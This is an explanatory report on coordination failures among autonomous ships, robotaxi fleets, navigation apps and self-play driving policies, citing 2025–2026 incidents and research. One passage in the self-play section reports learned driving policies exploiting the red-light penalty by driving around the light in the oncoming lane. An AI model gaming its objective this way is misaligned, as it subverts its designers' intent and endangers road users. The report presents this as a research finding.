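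Suppose an eastbound and a westbound ship are approaching each other head-on, each at 15 knots, and are 3 nautical miles apart. Their programs don't apply the COLREGs roles. Instead, they turn each ship towards whichever side looks clearer and recalculate every three minutes. Because of small measurement errors, the eastbound ship's program detects the other ship slightly to port and turns 20 degrees to starboard, while the westbound ship's program detects the other slightly to starboard and turns 20 degrees to port. Either turn alone would have prevented a collision, but because both ships have turned south, they are still on a collision course.

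Three minutes later the ships are 1.6 nautical miles apart. Each program predicts that the other ship will continue south, so both ships turn back north. By the time the programs recalculate, the ships are about 330 metres apart, little more than the length of a large ship.

The COLREGs would have prevented this at two points. Under Rule 14, both ships would have turned to starboard at the outset. Even after the first mistake, the westbound ship would have had to give way because the other was on its starboard side, while the eastbound ship held its course. The alternation is therefore most likely where the roles are unclear, such as between three ships or near the overtaking line. Rule 19 also removes the stand-on role for ships that cannot see each other in fog, so both have to act.

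In *Distributed Stochastic Search Algorithm for Multi-ship Encounter Situations*, Kim, Hirayama and Okimoto (2017) simulated four ships that started at the corners of a square and headed for the opposite corners. When each ship relied on radar and chose its own best course, the ships made sudden, large turns. When they exchanged their intended courses, they went smoothly to their destinations. This illustration covers a single encounter, and the researchers enlarged the safety distance to make the contrast clearer.

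A ship can also learn another's plan without radio. *Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles in High-traffic Waters* (2024) presents a planner that chooses its manoeuvres partly to find out which side another ship intends to pass on. This could work well with crewed ships, which may have no means of sending their intentions to a program. However, two such planners might each wait for the other to react, and mistake a manoeuvre meant as a test for a decision about which side to pass on.

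### Agreeing on courses by radio

Ships that share their intentions by radio can still repeatedly choose conflicting courses. If two ships receive each other's planned courses at the same moment and both revise their own, the new plans can clash just as the old ones did. This cycle takes seconds instead of the minutes it would take on the water, and it happens before either ship has turned. That is an improvement, but nothing guarantees that the cycle will end.

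Kim and colleagues compare three ways to end it. In all of them, each ship calculates a cost for every course from 45 degrees to port to 45 degrees to starboard, in 5-degree steps. A predicted collision adds 15 minutes divided by the time remaining, so one 12 minutes away adds 15/12, or 1.25. Turning away from the destination adds the angle divided by 180 degrees, so a 45-degree detour adds 0.25.

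In their earliest method, the ships first exchange their intended courses, then the cost reduction each could achieve by changing course. Among neighbouring ships, only the one with the largest reduction changes course, and ties go to the ship with the lower identity number. This prevents endless loops but takes two rounds of messages per change. The ships can also get stuck, with none changing course although a risk of collision remains. An improved version temporarily bars a stuck ship from its current course, so it has to try another.

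In the 2017 method, by contrast, every ship that has found a better course after an exchange adopts it with probability 1/2. Like the random choice between two cars at a narrow place, this soon breaks up a cycle in which two ships keep changing course at the same time. Each change needs only one round of messages, and in the four-ship test the ships agreed within a second.

In the simulations, no ship came closer to another than the required distance. With four ships, which had to stay at least 0.5 nautical miles apart, the closest pair passed at 0.518 nautical miles. In a test with twelve ships, the closest pass was at 1.0 nautical mile. The researchers also simulated the onward journeys of eight real ships in the Strait of Dover, using their positions, speeds and headings from AIS data. The closest pass there was at 0.55 nautical miles.

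These results depend on every ship taking part, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. The cost formula also fits poorly with the COLREGs. In their worked example, the lowest-cost way to avoid a collision 12 minutes ahead is a 5-degree turn, with a cost of only 0.028. Participating ships receive the plan by radio, but the officer of a crewed ship nearby might not notice such a small turn, and Rule 8 requires a turn that others can readily see. The formula also ignores any extra room beyond the safety limit, so a pass 33 metres outside it, like the closest one in the four-ship test, is rated perfectly safe. Adding a minimum turn and a cost for close passes would be a simple improvement. Hirayama, Miyake and colleagues later extended the method so that ships can change speed as well as course.

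The exchange also has a time limit. If the ships have not agreed when it expires, each follows the best-scoring course found so far, even if it is unsafe. A real ship would need a better default, such as slowing down or returning to its COLREGs role.

Akdağ, Solnør and Johansen (2022), in *Collaborative collision avoidance for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, found that very few studies of collision avoidance consider communication between ships, and that those studies usually involve only autonomous ships using AIS. They identify gaps in the treatment of uncooperative vessels and cybersecurity, and outline their own protocol. *Collaborative Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Ships Using Informed Scenario-Based Model Predictive Control* (2022) likewise notes that most algorithms use only the observed position and velocity of other ships.

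Akdağ and colleagues suggest building on the route exchange that projects have already explored with crewed ships. In the Sea Traffic Management project, people received the routes and could judge whether they still made sense. A program would need more information than the route, because an officer or a planning system may have chosen the waypoints hours earlier, before either ship had detected the other. If a ship leaves its route to avoid a fishing boat, the route it last sent becomes misleading just when other ships most need its plan. For collision avoidance, ships would therefore have to add a short-term plan for the next 10 or 15 minutes, update it at every change, and mark which parts they are committed to following.

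### Simulations and sea trials in 2025 and 2026

Commercial testing has concentrated on a single autonomous ship among other traffic. MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* reports that the Dutch research institute MARIN ran one company's navigation software through 55 benchmark scenarios in a simulator, some with several other vessels. Such tests can show how the software handles a three-ship conflict. Testing how ships predict each other's actions also requires the other simulated ships to react, preferably using software from another maker.

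At sea, Japan has gone furthest towards regular service. The 173-metre cargo ship Hokuren Maru No. 2 completed certification for autonomous navigation in commercial operation in February 2026 (*Japan Certifies Its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation*, The Maritime Executive, 2026). Its route is busy with fishing vessels and often foggy. In its first tests, which began in 2023, the autonomous system ran 96% of the time on average, but this does not show how it behaved in close encounters. In Rotterdam, a 135-metre inland container vessel sailed between terminals among ordinary traffic (*Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping*, The Maritime Executive).

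In two other trials, a ship communicated with a port system or other vessels. MarineLink's *Car Carrier Elder Leader Trials Autonomous Nav System* (2026) describes a car carrier that sent its voyage plan to prototypes of Singapore's new port traffic system in April 2026, with the master and a pilot on board. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* describes a 3.5-hour trial off California, where the shipbuilder HD Hyundai and the defence company Anduril showed the US Navy an autonomous 368-ton vessel. The trial included coordinated operations with several vessels. The two companies had integrated their software beforehand, which makes coordination much easier than between vessels whose software has not been integrated.

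None of these accounts describes independently built autonomous ships negotiating with each other. Navies or companies may have tried it without publishing the results. The available evidence that ships from different makers can agree on a manoeuvre comes from simulations in which every ship runs the same algorithm.

### Several programs aboard one ship

Programs on a single ship can also give conflicting advice. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory studied this in its Intelligent Ship project, which connected several decision-making programs and human officers aboard a simulated warship. One program handled navigation under the COLREGs, another assessed threats and assigned weapons, and another managed power and propulsion. A course that suits the weapons may not avoid a collision, so the project included a program to arbitrate between conflicting recommendations.

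In a 2021 presentation, *The UK's Intelligent Ship Project*, Joshua Cox listed "Is there any emergent behaviour?" among the questions for the evaluation. The evaluation was poorly suited to answering it. According to Cooke and Tate (2023) in *Intelligent Ship Phase 2 Summary Information to Support Phase 3 Proposals*, the tests mainly assessed usability, and most areas had only one program, so there was little chance to compare competing decisions. In five runs, connecting the programs seemed to make officers feel less rushed. It also seemed to reduce their awareness of the situation in the planning and transit exercises, though the order of the runs may explain this. The developers also found that different programs represented time, heading and position in different ways, which could also happen between two ships.

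A program that observed only the simulated ship's movements could predict its course with high accuracy. Cooke and Tate suggest this is because the ship navigated predictably under the COLREGs. A warship may want to avoid being predictable, but the result is encouraging for merchant ships, because ships that follow the rules consistently may give each other some of the information that intent messages would.

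### Silent vessels, false positions and lost links

Many small craft do not have to carry AIS, so an autonomous ship must find them with its own sensors. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) recommends that collision avoidance use AIS without depending on it. The EIN Presswire press release *Lloyd's Register assesses AI navigation technology in live vessel trial* reports that a camera system on a container ship in the Mediterranean detected small vessels that did not always appear on radar or AIS. The system supported a human crew, and the release gives no detection rates.

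A silent vessel can also disrupt an agreement between two communicating ships. Suppose they meet head-on and agree that both will turn to starboard, but one then detects a fishing boat on that side. Rule 18 requires power-driven ships to keep clear of vessels engaged in fishing, so that ship can no longer turn as agreed. It needs to cancel the agreement at once, and the other ship must have enough room to avoid a collision by its own manoeuvre.

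AIS data can be wrong because of a faulty receiver, a careless entry by the crew or deliberate falsification. Radar is a good check because it measures another ship's distance and direction directly, whereas AIS gives a position that the receiving ship must compare with its own. If one ship's AIS position disagrees with radar, that ship's data is probably wrong. If AIS shows every ship half a nautical mile too far north, the fault is more likely in the receiving ship's own satellite positioning. Rule 7 gives an even simpler test that needs only a camera and a compass. If the bearing of an approaching ship hardly changes, there is a risk of collision.

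A car that loses contact with its operator can often pull over, but a ship that loses its link to shore at 15 knots covers a quarter of a nautical mile every minute, and stopping may break its duty to keep its course and speed. Collision avoidance therefore has to run on board. A reasonable fallback would be for the ship to complete any manoeuvre it has committed to, slow down once it is clear of other traffic, and broadcast that nobody on shore is supervising it. Other ships' programs would need to account for this fallback in advance. Otherwise they might plan to pass behind a ship that has slowed down, as the eastbound ship did in the three-ship example. If a satellite failure cuts off many ships in a busy strait, they could all slow down within minutes of each other.

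## Failures and congestion across whole fleets

A satellite failure that slows every ship in a strait is a correlated failure, in which many units fail at once from one shared cause. Robotaxis in one fleet have even more in common than ships do, since they run the same software, use the same maps and rely on the same remote staff.

### Independent and correlated requests for help

Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars, and each has a 0.1% chance per hour of needing help from a remote worker. The company can expect 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 request an hour. If the cars need help independently of each other, five or more requests would arrive in the same hour only about once in 270 hours. Forty remote workers who take a minute per request would have almost nothing to do.

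Suppose a power cut makes all 1,000 cars request help at once. The forty workers clear 40 requests a minute, so the last car gets its answer after 25 minutes, and the average wait is 13 minutes.

The average request rate gives almost no warning of such an event. If one happens every 10,000 hours (about 14 months), the fleet's average rises from 1 request an hour to 1.1. For a single car, the chance per hour rises from 0.1% to 0.11%, which no test of one car would detect. Preparing for the event is also expensive, because the company would need 200 workers to answer every car within five minutes, and they would be idle nearly all the time.

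Only the queue, not the simultaneous requests, is emergent behaviour in the strict sense. The power cut affects each car separately, but each car's wait depends on how many others are making requests.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

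Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can safely proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. For a single car the check is sensible, because a short wait is much less harmful than a collision.

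According to the filing, the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates how often cars were waiting for an answer at a dark signal. A summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, incorrectly gives the number of stops as the number of cars, stating that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which is more than Waymo had in the city.

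Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. If the number was similar in December and each answer took a minute, they could have handled 70 requests a minute. The 7,000 crossings averaged about 11 a minute over eleven hours, which would have been well within the staff's capacity even if every crossing had required a check.

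The requests must therefore have been bunched together, taken much longer than a minute each, or come partly from cars that were stuck for other reasons. Some requests could also have led to more. A car waiting at a junction blocks the cars behind it, which may then request help too, and a car that has been helped may soon reach another dark signal and need help again. If each request takes four minutes, seventy workers can clear 17.5 a minute. If 20 a minute arrive, the backlog grows by 150 an hour.

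CBS News instead blames a mobile network failure that cut the cars off from Waymo. Axios also reports that the outage knocked out mobile networks. In both of its accounts, Waymo blames the number of requests and does not mention lost connections. Both explanations could be true, since a poor connection would have made each request take longer.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six identified the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another was in the way when firefighters reached the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests.

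Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Ending rides did not clear the streets, because the cars still had to park or drive back to their depots through the same dark junctions. Waymo's hotline for emergency services was overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The mayor ended up texting Waymo's chief executive the locations of blocked streets, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

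SFMTA cautions that these records were not designed to measure the effect of robotaxis, and that this effect is hard to separate from that of the blackout itself. Busy staff also left some incidents unrecorded.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. One decision then replaces hundreds of separate requests. However, a wrong decision would make hundreds of cars across the region less cautious at the same time.

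When another power cut affected traffic signals on 18 July 2026, Waymo chose to pause part of its San Francisco service, according to World Journal's *Waymo國慶日堵塞交通 掀新一輪無人車監管討論*. The pause was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the outage did not fully test the new system.

### Gridlock on 4 July 2026

Two weeks earlier, Waymos had blocked streets in San Francisco on the night of the Independence Day fireworks. The city had moved the display to the Golden Gate Bridge, and an estimated 100,000 people came. Public transport could not handle the 41,000 additional riders that day, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Half-mile bus lines, crippling gridlock* (2026). *Lack of Good Transit is the Real Culprit* (Kucera, 2026) notes that the area has no rail connection and that shuttle buses were stuck in traffic before the show began. There would have been a severe jam even without robotaxis.

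The robotaxis then made the gridlock worse. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens of stranded Waymos, while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports about one dozen. Some cars sat in traffic so long that their batteries ran out. Tow trucks had to get through the same jam, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

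SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) summarises a San Francisco Chronicle report that gives the clearest sign of a group effect. A disabled Waymo stopped at a junction, and other Waymos lined up behind it instead of driving around it. Human drivers further back slowly realised that the line was not moving and overtook it. Plausibly, each Waymo's software treated the car ahead as waiting in ordinary traffic. If so, every Waymo that joined the line would have made the same mistake because they all ran the same software. Waymo has not confirmed this. It blamed extreme congestion and, in a statement to Gazetteer SF for *Take me Waymo, I’m home*, unplanned road closures.

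At least two Waymos also drove over lit fireworks that night, and one caught fire. These incidents happened in different parts of the city from the gridlock, and nothing suggests a connection, though news reports often describe them together.

The December and July events had different triggers. In December many cars were waiting for answers, while in July they were caught in a jam that had already formed. But in both cases help was slowest to arrive when many cars needed it at once.

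### Other halts in 2026

In several other cases, a company or a regulator stopped the cars deliberately. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that a June recall covered nearly the whole Waymo fleet after several cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) quotes the company linking the halt to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

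The next day, Waymo paused its service throughout the Bay Area because of floods. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in an incident register, reports only two stuck or disabled cars and says Waymo had already reduced its fleet because of the forecast. The halts came a day apart by coincidence, since one concerned construction zones and the other the weather.

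Deliberate halts are also correlated, because one flaw in shared software can take thousands of cars off a type of road at once. They do less harm than a blackout if the cars can finish their trips and park first, but passengers who depend on the service still lose the whole fleet at the same moment.

### The cars that honked at each other

A harmless case from 2024 shows how a rule that works well for one car can cause problems in a group. Waymo had programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close to them, to prevent low-speed collisions. This worked well on streets. That summer, Waymo began using a parking lot in San Francisco for cars waiting between rides. The cars kept reversing near each other as they entered and left spaces, and their honking woke the neighbours, sometimes at four in the morning.

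Waymo acknowledged that it had not expected the situation to arise so often in its own parking lots, and changed the software. Every car had followed its rule correctly. The warning would have seemed useful in a test of one car among human drivers, and only a test with many Waymos in a small space would have revealed the problem. The confirmation check at dark signals was a similar rule, but it adversely affected people who needed an ambulance.

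### Braess's paradox

Cars can also delay each other when all of them are working properly, because each takes the fastest route. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every journey slower.

Suppose 4,000 cars drive from a start to a destination through either town A or town B. The road from the start to A is narrow and takes n/100 minutes when n cars use it. The road from A to the destination is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road, but with the wide one first. The cars divide evenly, so each route takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

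Now the authorities build a link from A to B that takes no time to drive. The narrow road to A takes at most 40 minutes, even if all 4,000 cars use it, so it is faster than the 45-minute road to B. From A, the link and the second narrow road also take at most 40 minutes, less than the 45-minute road from A to the destination. Every driver therefore takes both narrow roads, and the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by changing back, because either of the old routes now takes 85 minutes.

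The link could shorten the average journey slightly if only some cars used it. If 500 cars took the link and the rest divided evenly between the old routes, the average journey would take 64.7 minutes, slightly less than before. But those 500 would arrive in 45 minutes and everyone else in 67.5, so the others would want to use the link as well. A company that controlled all 4,000 cars could enforce the better arrangement and have the cars take turns using the link, but a navigation app cannot do this if it promises each user the fastest route.

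Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos (2002), in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?*, proved that if the delay on every road rises linearly with traffic, the average journey under selfish route choice takes at most 4/3 as long as it would under the best possible routing. In Braess's example, the ratio is 80/64.7, or 1.24.

A simpler network reaches the limit of 4/3. Suppose one road always takes 60 minutes, and another takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it and needs 60 minutes. If half the drivers took each road, the journeys would take 60 and 30 minutes, an average of 45. The journey when everyone takes the second road is therefore 4/3 as long as this average.

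Delays on real roads rise slowly at first and then steeply as the road fills up. If the delay on the second road grew with the fourth power of the share of drivers instead, the ratio would be about 2.15, so the 4/3 limit is not guaranteed to hold in a congested city. Hyejin Youn and colleagues modelled the roads of Boston, New York and London with more realistic delays in *Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2008), and estimated that selfish routing adds up to about 30% to drivers' travel time. They also found streets whose closure would speed up traffic in the model.

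### Rerouting on the same data

Unlike Braess's drivers, drivers who all react to the same slightly old data may not settle into a stable pattern. Suppose 2,000 cars set out every half-hour and choose between two roads, each of which takes 10 + n/100 minutes for n cars. With 1,000 cars on each road, the journey takes 20 minutes. If 1,100 cars in one group take the first road and 900 take the second, the journeys take 21 and 19 minutes. If every car in the next group then follows an app that recommends the faster road, all 2,000 take the second road and need 30 minutes. The app now shows that the first road is empty, so it sends the whole of the following group there.

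Good information has made every journey 50% longer. If only 200 of the 2,000 cars followed the app and the rest split evenly between the roads, the number of cars on each road would swing only between 900 and 1,100, and the average journey would take 20.1 minutes. The harm therefore depends on how many cars follow the same advice.

The app can prevent most of the swing by redirecting only some cars, chosen at random. Suppose all 2,000 cars start on one road, and each update moves a tenth of the slower road's traffic to the other. After six updates, the split is 1,063 to 937, and from then on each road stays within about 60 cars of an even split. Sending the advice to different cars at different times works in much the same way.

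An app could also calculate how its own advice will change the traffic, but this becomes harder when several companies do it separately. Suppose the roads carry 1,200 and 800 cars. Two companies each calculate correctly that 200 cars should move, and each moves 200 of its own. The result is 800 and 1,200, and at the next update they move them all back. In general, if k companies each correct a share s of the imbalance they measure, each update multiplies the imbalance by

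1 − ks.

If two companies each correct the whole imbalance between the roads, they multiply it by −1 each time, so traffic keeps swinging back and forth. With three companies the factor is −2, and the imbalance doubles each time until a road runs out of cars to move. If all three correct only half the imbalance, the factor is −0.5 and the traffic settles. Cars that adjust their message rates on a shared radio channel face the same problem, and smaller corrections help there too.

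### Evidence from navigation apps

In *Decision dynamics in a traffic scenario* (2000), Joachim Wahle and colleagues simulated drivers who chose between two routes based on reported travel times. In the simulation, traffic swung back and forth between the routes. Such swings are harder to measure clearly on real roads, partly because the companies that run navigation apps hold most of the data.

Shared advice has also had more visible effects. In June 2019, Google Maps sent drivers around a crash near Denver's airport along a dirt road. Rain had turned the road to mud, and a few cars got stuck, trapping about 100 others behind them. During wildfires in December 2017, Los Angeles police asked drivers to avoid navigation apps, which were recommending streets that were empty because of the fire. In 2018 the town of Leonia, New Jersey, closed most of its side streets to non-residents at rush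 hour because apps were sending commuters through them.

Despite these cases, the apps may still improve traffic overall. In 2021, Google's researchers used a simulation of Salt Lake City to estimate that Google Maps reduces travel time and emissions on average. The estimate is not independent, since Google runs the app, but it is plausible because an app also steers people away from crashes and bad routes. Most of the time, the gain from better information probably outweighs the loss from herding. The risk is greatest when a sudden closure sends many cars toward the same alternative route.

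Simulations also support the remedies. *Proactive Vehicular Traffic Rerouting for Lower Travel Time* (Juan Pan and colleagues, 2013) tested several ways of spreading cars over alternative routes, and the best methods took account of the routes already given to other cars. But some drivers must accept a slower route for everyone's benefit, and they may ignore the advice or switch to another app. A robotaxi follows whatever route its operator sends, so a fleet could apply these methods more reliably, although its passengers may still object to a slower ride.

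### Fleet sizes in late 2026

Waymo had more than 2,500 cars at the turn of the year, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Dimauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026) reports that the company had about 4,000 by October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Tesla's fleet is growing quickly too. On 11 November, the Texas state register listed 1,302 Tesla robotaxis and 1,297 Waymos, according to Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026), though not every registered car is necessarily in service.

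If all 4,000 Waymo cars requested help at once, 70 workers who took a minute per request would need 57 minutes to answer them. With 20,000 cars and the same staff, they would need almost five hours. Waymo will presumably hire more people, but if staff numbers only keep pace with the fleet, answering every request would still take 57 minutes. A faulty software update or a failure in the company's cloud could cause this, but a local blackout could not, because the cars are spread over many cities.

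There are still too few robotaxis for their route choices to cause much congestion, except where many gather, such as near a depot or after a concert. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California in September. Its cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger. These empty trips add to traffic, but they are the easiest to spread across different routes, because there is no passenger to delay.

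## Driving systems that learn, negotiate and adapt to each other

Engineers wrote the cruise controllers and right-of-way rules described earlier, so other engineers can read and analyse them. Some driving software instead learns its behaviour through practice, and nobody writes down the rules it follows. When several such systems share a road, each also learns from how the others behave.

### How several cars learn at once

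Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software's policy, usually a neural network, takes in what a car observes and gives each possible action a probability. A simulator moves the car using an action picked according to those probabilities, then awards points for progress and deducts points for collisions. The training program raises the probability of actions that earned more points than expected and lowers the probability of the others. This cycle repeats many millions of times. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several cars learn in the same simulation, so each car's score also depends on what the others do.

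Take a northbound and a southbound car that meet where a street narrows. A car earns 1 point if it goes while the other waits, loses 5 if both go, and gets nothing if it waits. If the southbound car goes with probability q, the northbound car's average score for going is

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 5 = 1 − 6q.

Going therefore gains points on average only if q is below 1/6. If the southbound car goes 10% of the time, the northbound car gains an average of 0.4 points by going, and it learns to go more often. But the southbound car may be learning the same thing. Once both go half the time, going loses 2 points on average, and what they learned earlier is wrong. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity. The best choice for each learner keeps changing because the others are learning too.

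In this example, the cars eventually settle into a convention. Once the northbound car goes slightly more than 1/6 of the time and the southbound car slightly less, the northbound car does better by going and the southbound car does better by waiting. Further training widens the difference until the northbound car always goes and the southbound car always waits. A slightly different start would have produced the opposite convention, which works just as well.

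Robotaxi fleets could face a slower form of the same problem. If two companies each retrain their software on recordings of the other's cars, each new version will be adapted to an old version of the other company's software.

### What self-play has produced

In self-play, one policy controls all the learning cars and learns from all their experience. The policy always has partners at its own skill level and needs no human examples. Programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go learned this way.

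*Emergent Behaviors in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017) is an early study that used reinforcement learning to examine mixed traffic. A learned policy controlled some of the simulated cars, and a standard car-following formula represented human drivers. The automated cars learned to form platoons, spread themselves across lanes and weave through a junction without stopping, though nobody had programmed them to do so.

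*Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017), from the same group, describes related experiments. On a two-lane ring with 44 vehicles, six automated cars started in the outer lane, split evenly between the lanes and prevented stop-and-go waves in both. On a figure-of-eight track with 14 cars, one automated car raised the average speed by about half. With all 14 automated, the average speed was 2.5 times as high according to the paper's table, and almost three times according to its text. However, one policy controlled all the automated cars, so they were not separate learners. That policy received the position and speed of every vehicle and was trained to raise the average speed of all traffic, whereas rival companies' cars have no such common policy or goal.

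*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes training on a far larger scale. Its simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds in parallel, with up to 150 road users in each. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors. Cars earned points for reaching their goals and lost points for collisions, red lights and harsh movements. The researchers gave each car different random weights for these items, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against traffic. No car could observe another's weights, so the policy had to cope with all these styles.

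Although the researchers did not script any traffic situations, the cars learned to merge in turn, cross junctions without signals, clear occasional gridlocks and turn round in several moves to avoid a blocked road. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion steps, they avoided collisions, but only cars on the right got through; after 100 billion, every car did.

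The policy beat the best specialised programs on three standard benchmarks without training on any of them. On the one based on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged only five of these to be avoidable and its own fault. In long simulations it drove more than 3 million km between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. Every other car in those simulations ran the same policy with its weights set to favour safety, so the comparison is biased in the policy's favour, and the 3 million km figure mainly shows that the policy works very well with copies of itself.

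In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it in a real car. Their networks were about a tenth of the size, and the one they studied most closely trained on only 57 years of driving. It did much worse on the benchmarks overall, but the paper shows more clearly which traffic rules emerge without being programmed. In 127 of 128 tests, the car moved into the correct lane before turning. In another 63 tests, two cars approached a junction or roundabout on a collision course, one on the main road and one behind a give-way line. They never collided, but in 59% of the tests the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. Hiding the line from the cars changed the outcome in only one test, so they evidently decided who went first in some other way.

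Some cars also avoided the penalty for running a red light by driving around it in the oncoming lane, because the simulator represented the light only as a line across the lane that entered the junction. In other cases, a car driven by the policy pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car controlled by the benchmark. Both braked in time, but then neither did anything to clear the way. The researchers conclude that their policies rely too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles.

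Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, address the risk that self-play produces effective but "alien" conventions that do not work with people. They first train a small network to imitate recorded human drivers. During self-play, they then add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

training loss = self-play loss + λ × difference from the imitation network.

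The difference term compares the probabilities that the two networks give to each action, and λ sets its weight. In tests on 10,000 scenes with recorded human traffic, pure self-play caused collisions in 2.1% of scenes. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data reduced this to 0.7%. A program that mainly imitated people, trained on 52 days of data, caused collisions in 1.6%. However, the human data made the self-play cars leave the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%. Because the recorded drivers could not react, the test shows whether a car fits in with what people did, but not whether it can negotiate with them. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving to guide self-play in a similar way.

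### Incompatible conventions

A convention that works within one fleet can fail when the fleet meets another. For example, one maker's cars might learn "first to arrive goes" and another's might learn "the car on the right goes". When one car from each maker reaches a crossing, the two rules agree if the car on the right arrives first. If the car on the left arrives first, both cars go if the left-hand car follows the arrival rule, and both wait if the right-hand car does. If each car is equally likely to arrive first, half of the encounters between the two makers' cars fail.

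Cars in the smaller fleet fail in a larger share of their encounters. If one maker has 10% of the cars and cars meet at random, 45% of its cars' encounters fail, compared with 5% for the larger maker's cars. The smaller maker therefore has a strong reason to copy the larger one's convention, even if its own is better. Real cars would fail less often than this, because they can observe each other's movements and correct a bad start.

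The Tartu results show how learned behaviour could clash with traffic law. If a car with learned behaviour stops on the main road to let in a car from the side road, the second car may follow the law and keep waiting, so neither moves. If a car on the side road has learned to rely on being let in, a driver on the main road who relies on having priority may not brake for it.

### Cross-play and other-play

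Researchers can detect incompatible conventions with a cross-play test. They train several policies separately, test each with copies of itself and with each of the others, and put the average scores in a table, with the self-pairings on the diagonal. If a successful encounter scores 1 and a failure 0, the two makers above would score 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses such a table to identify which policies share a convention. It also notes that an adaptive policy can follow several conventions, depending on its partner.

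*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) includes a cross-play test that paired driving policies from five separate self-play training runs. The policies did about as well together as with copies of themselves, which is good evidence that self-play does not always produce incompatible conventions. But all five runs used the same training method. The result would be more reassuring if it held between policies from different companies, which would also differ in their goals, data and software.

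*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposes a training method for partners that have never met, and gives cars from several firms as an example. It illustrates the method with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, because two copies of a policy can agree on any of them. Two separately trained policies will probably have settled on different levers, so they average only 1/9, or 0.11 points. Other-play chooses the 0.9 lever, the only one both players can single out without agreeing beforehand.

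In self-play, training maximises J(π₁, π₂), the average score when the two players follow policies π₁ and π₂. Other-play instead maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over every relabelling φ that leaves the problem unchanged. In the lever game, φ swaps the nine equal levers. On a road without an established side to drive on, it could be a mirror image.

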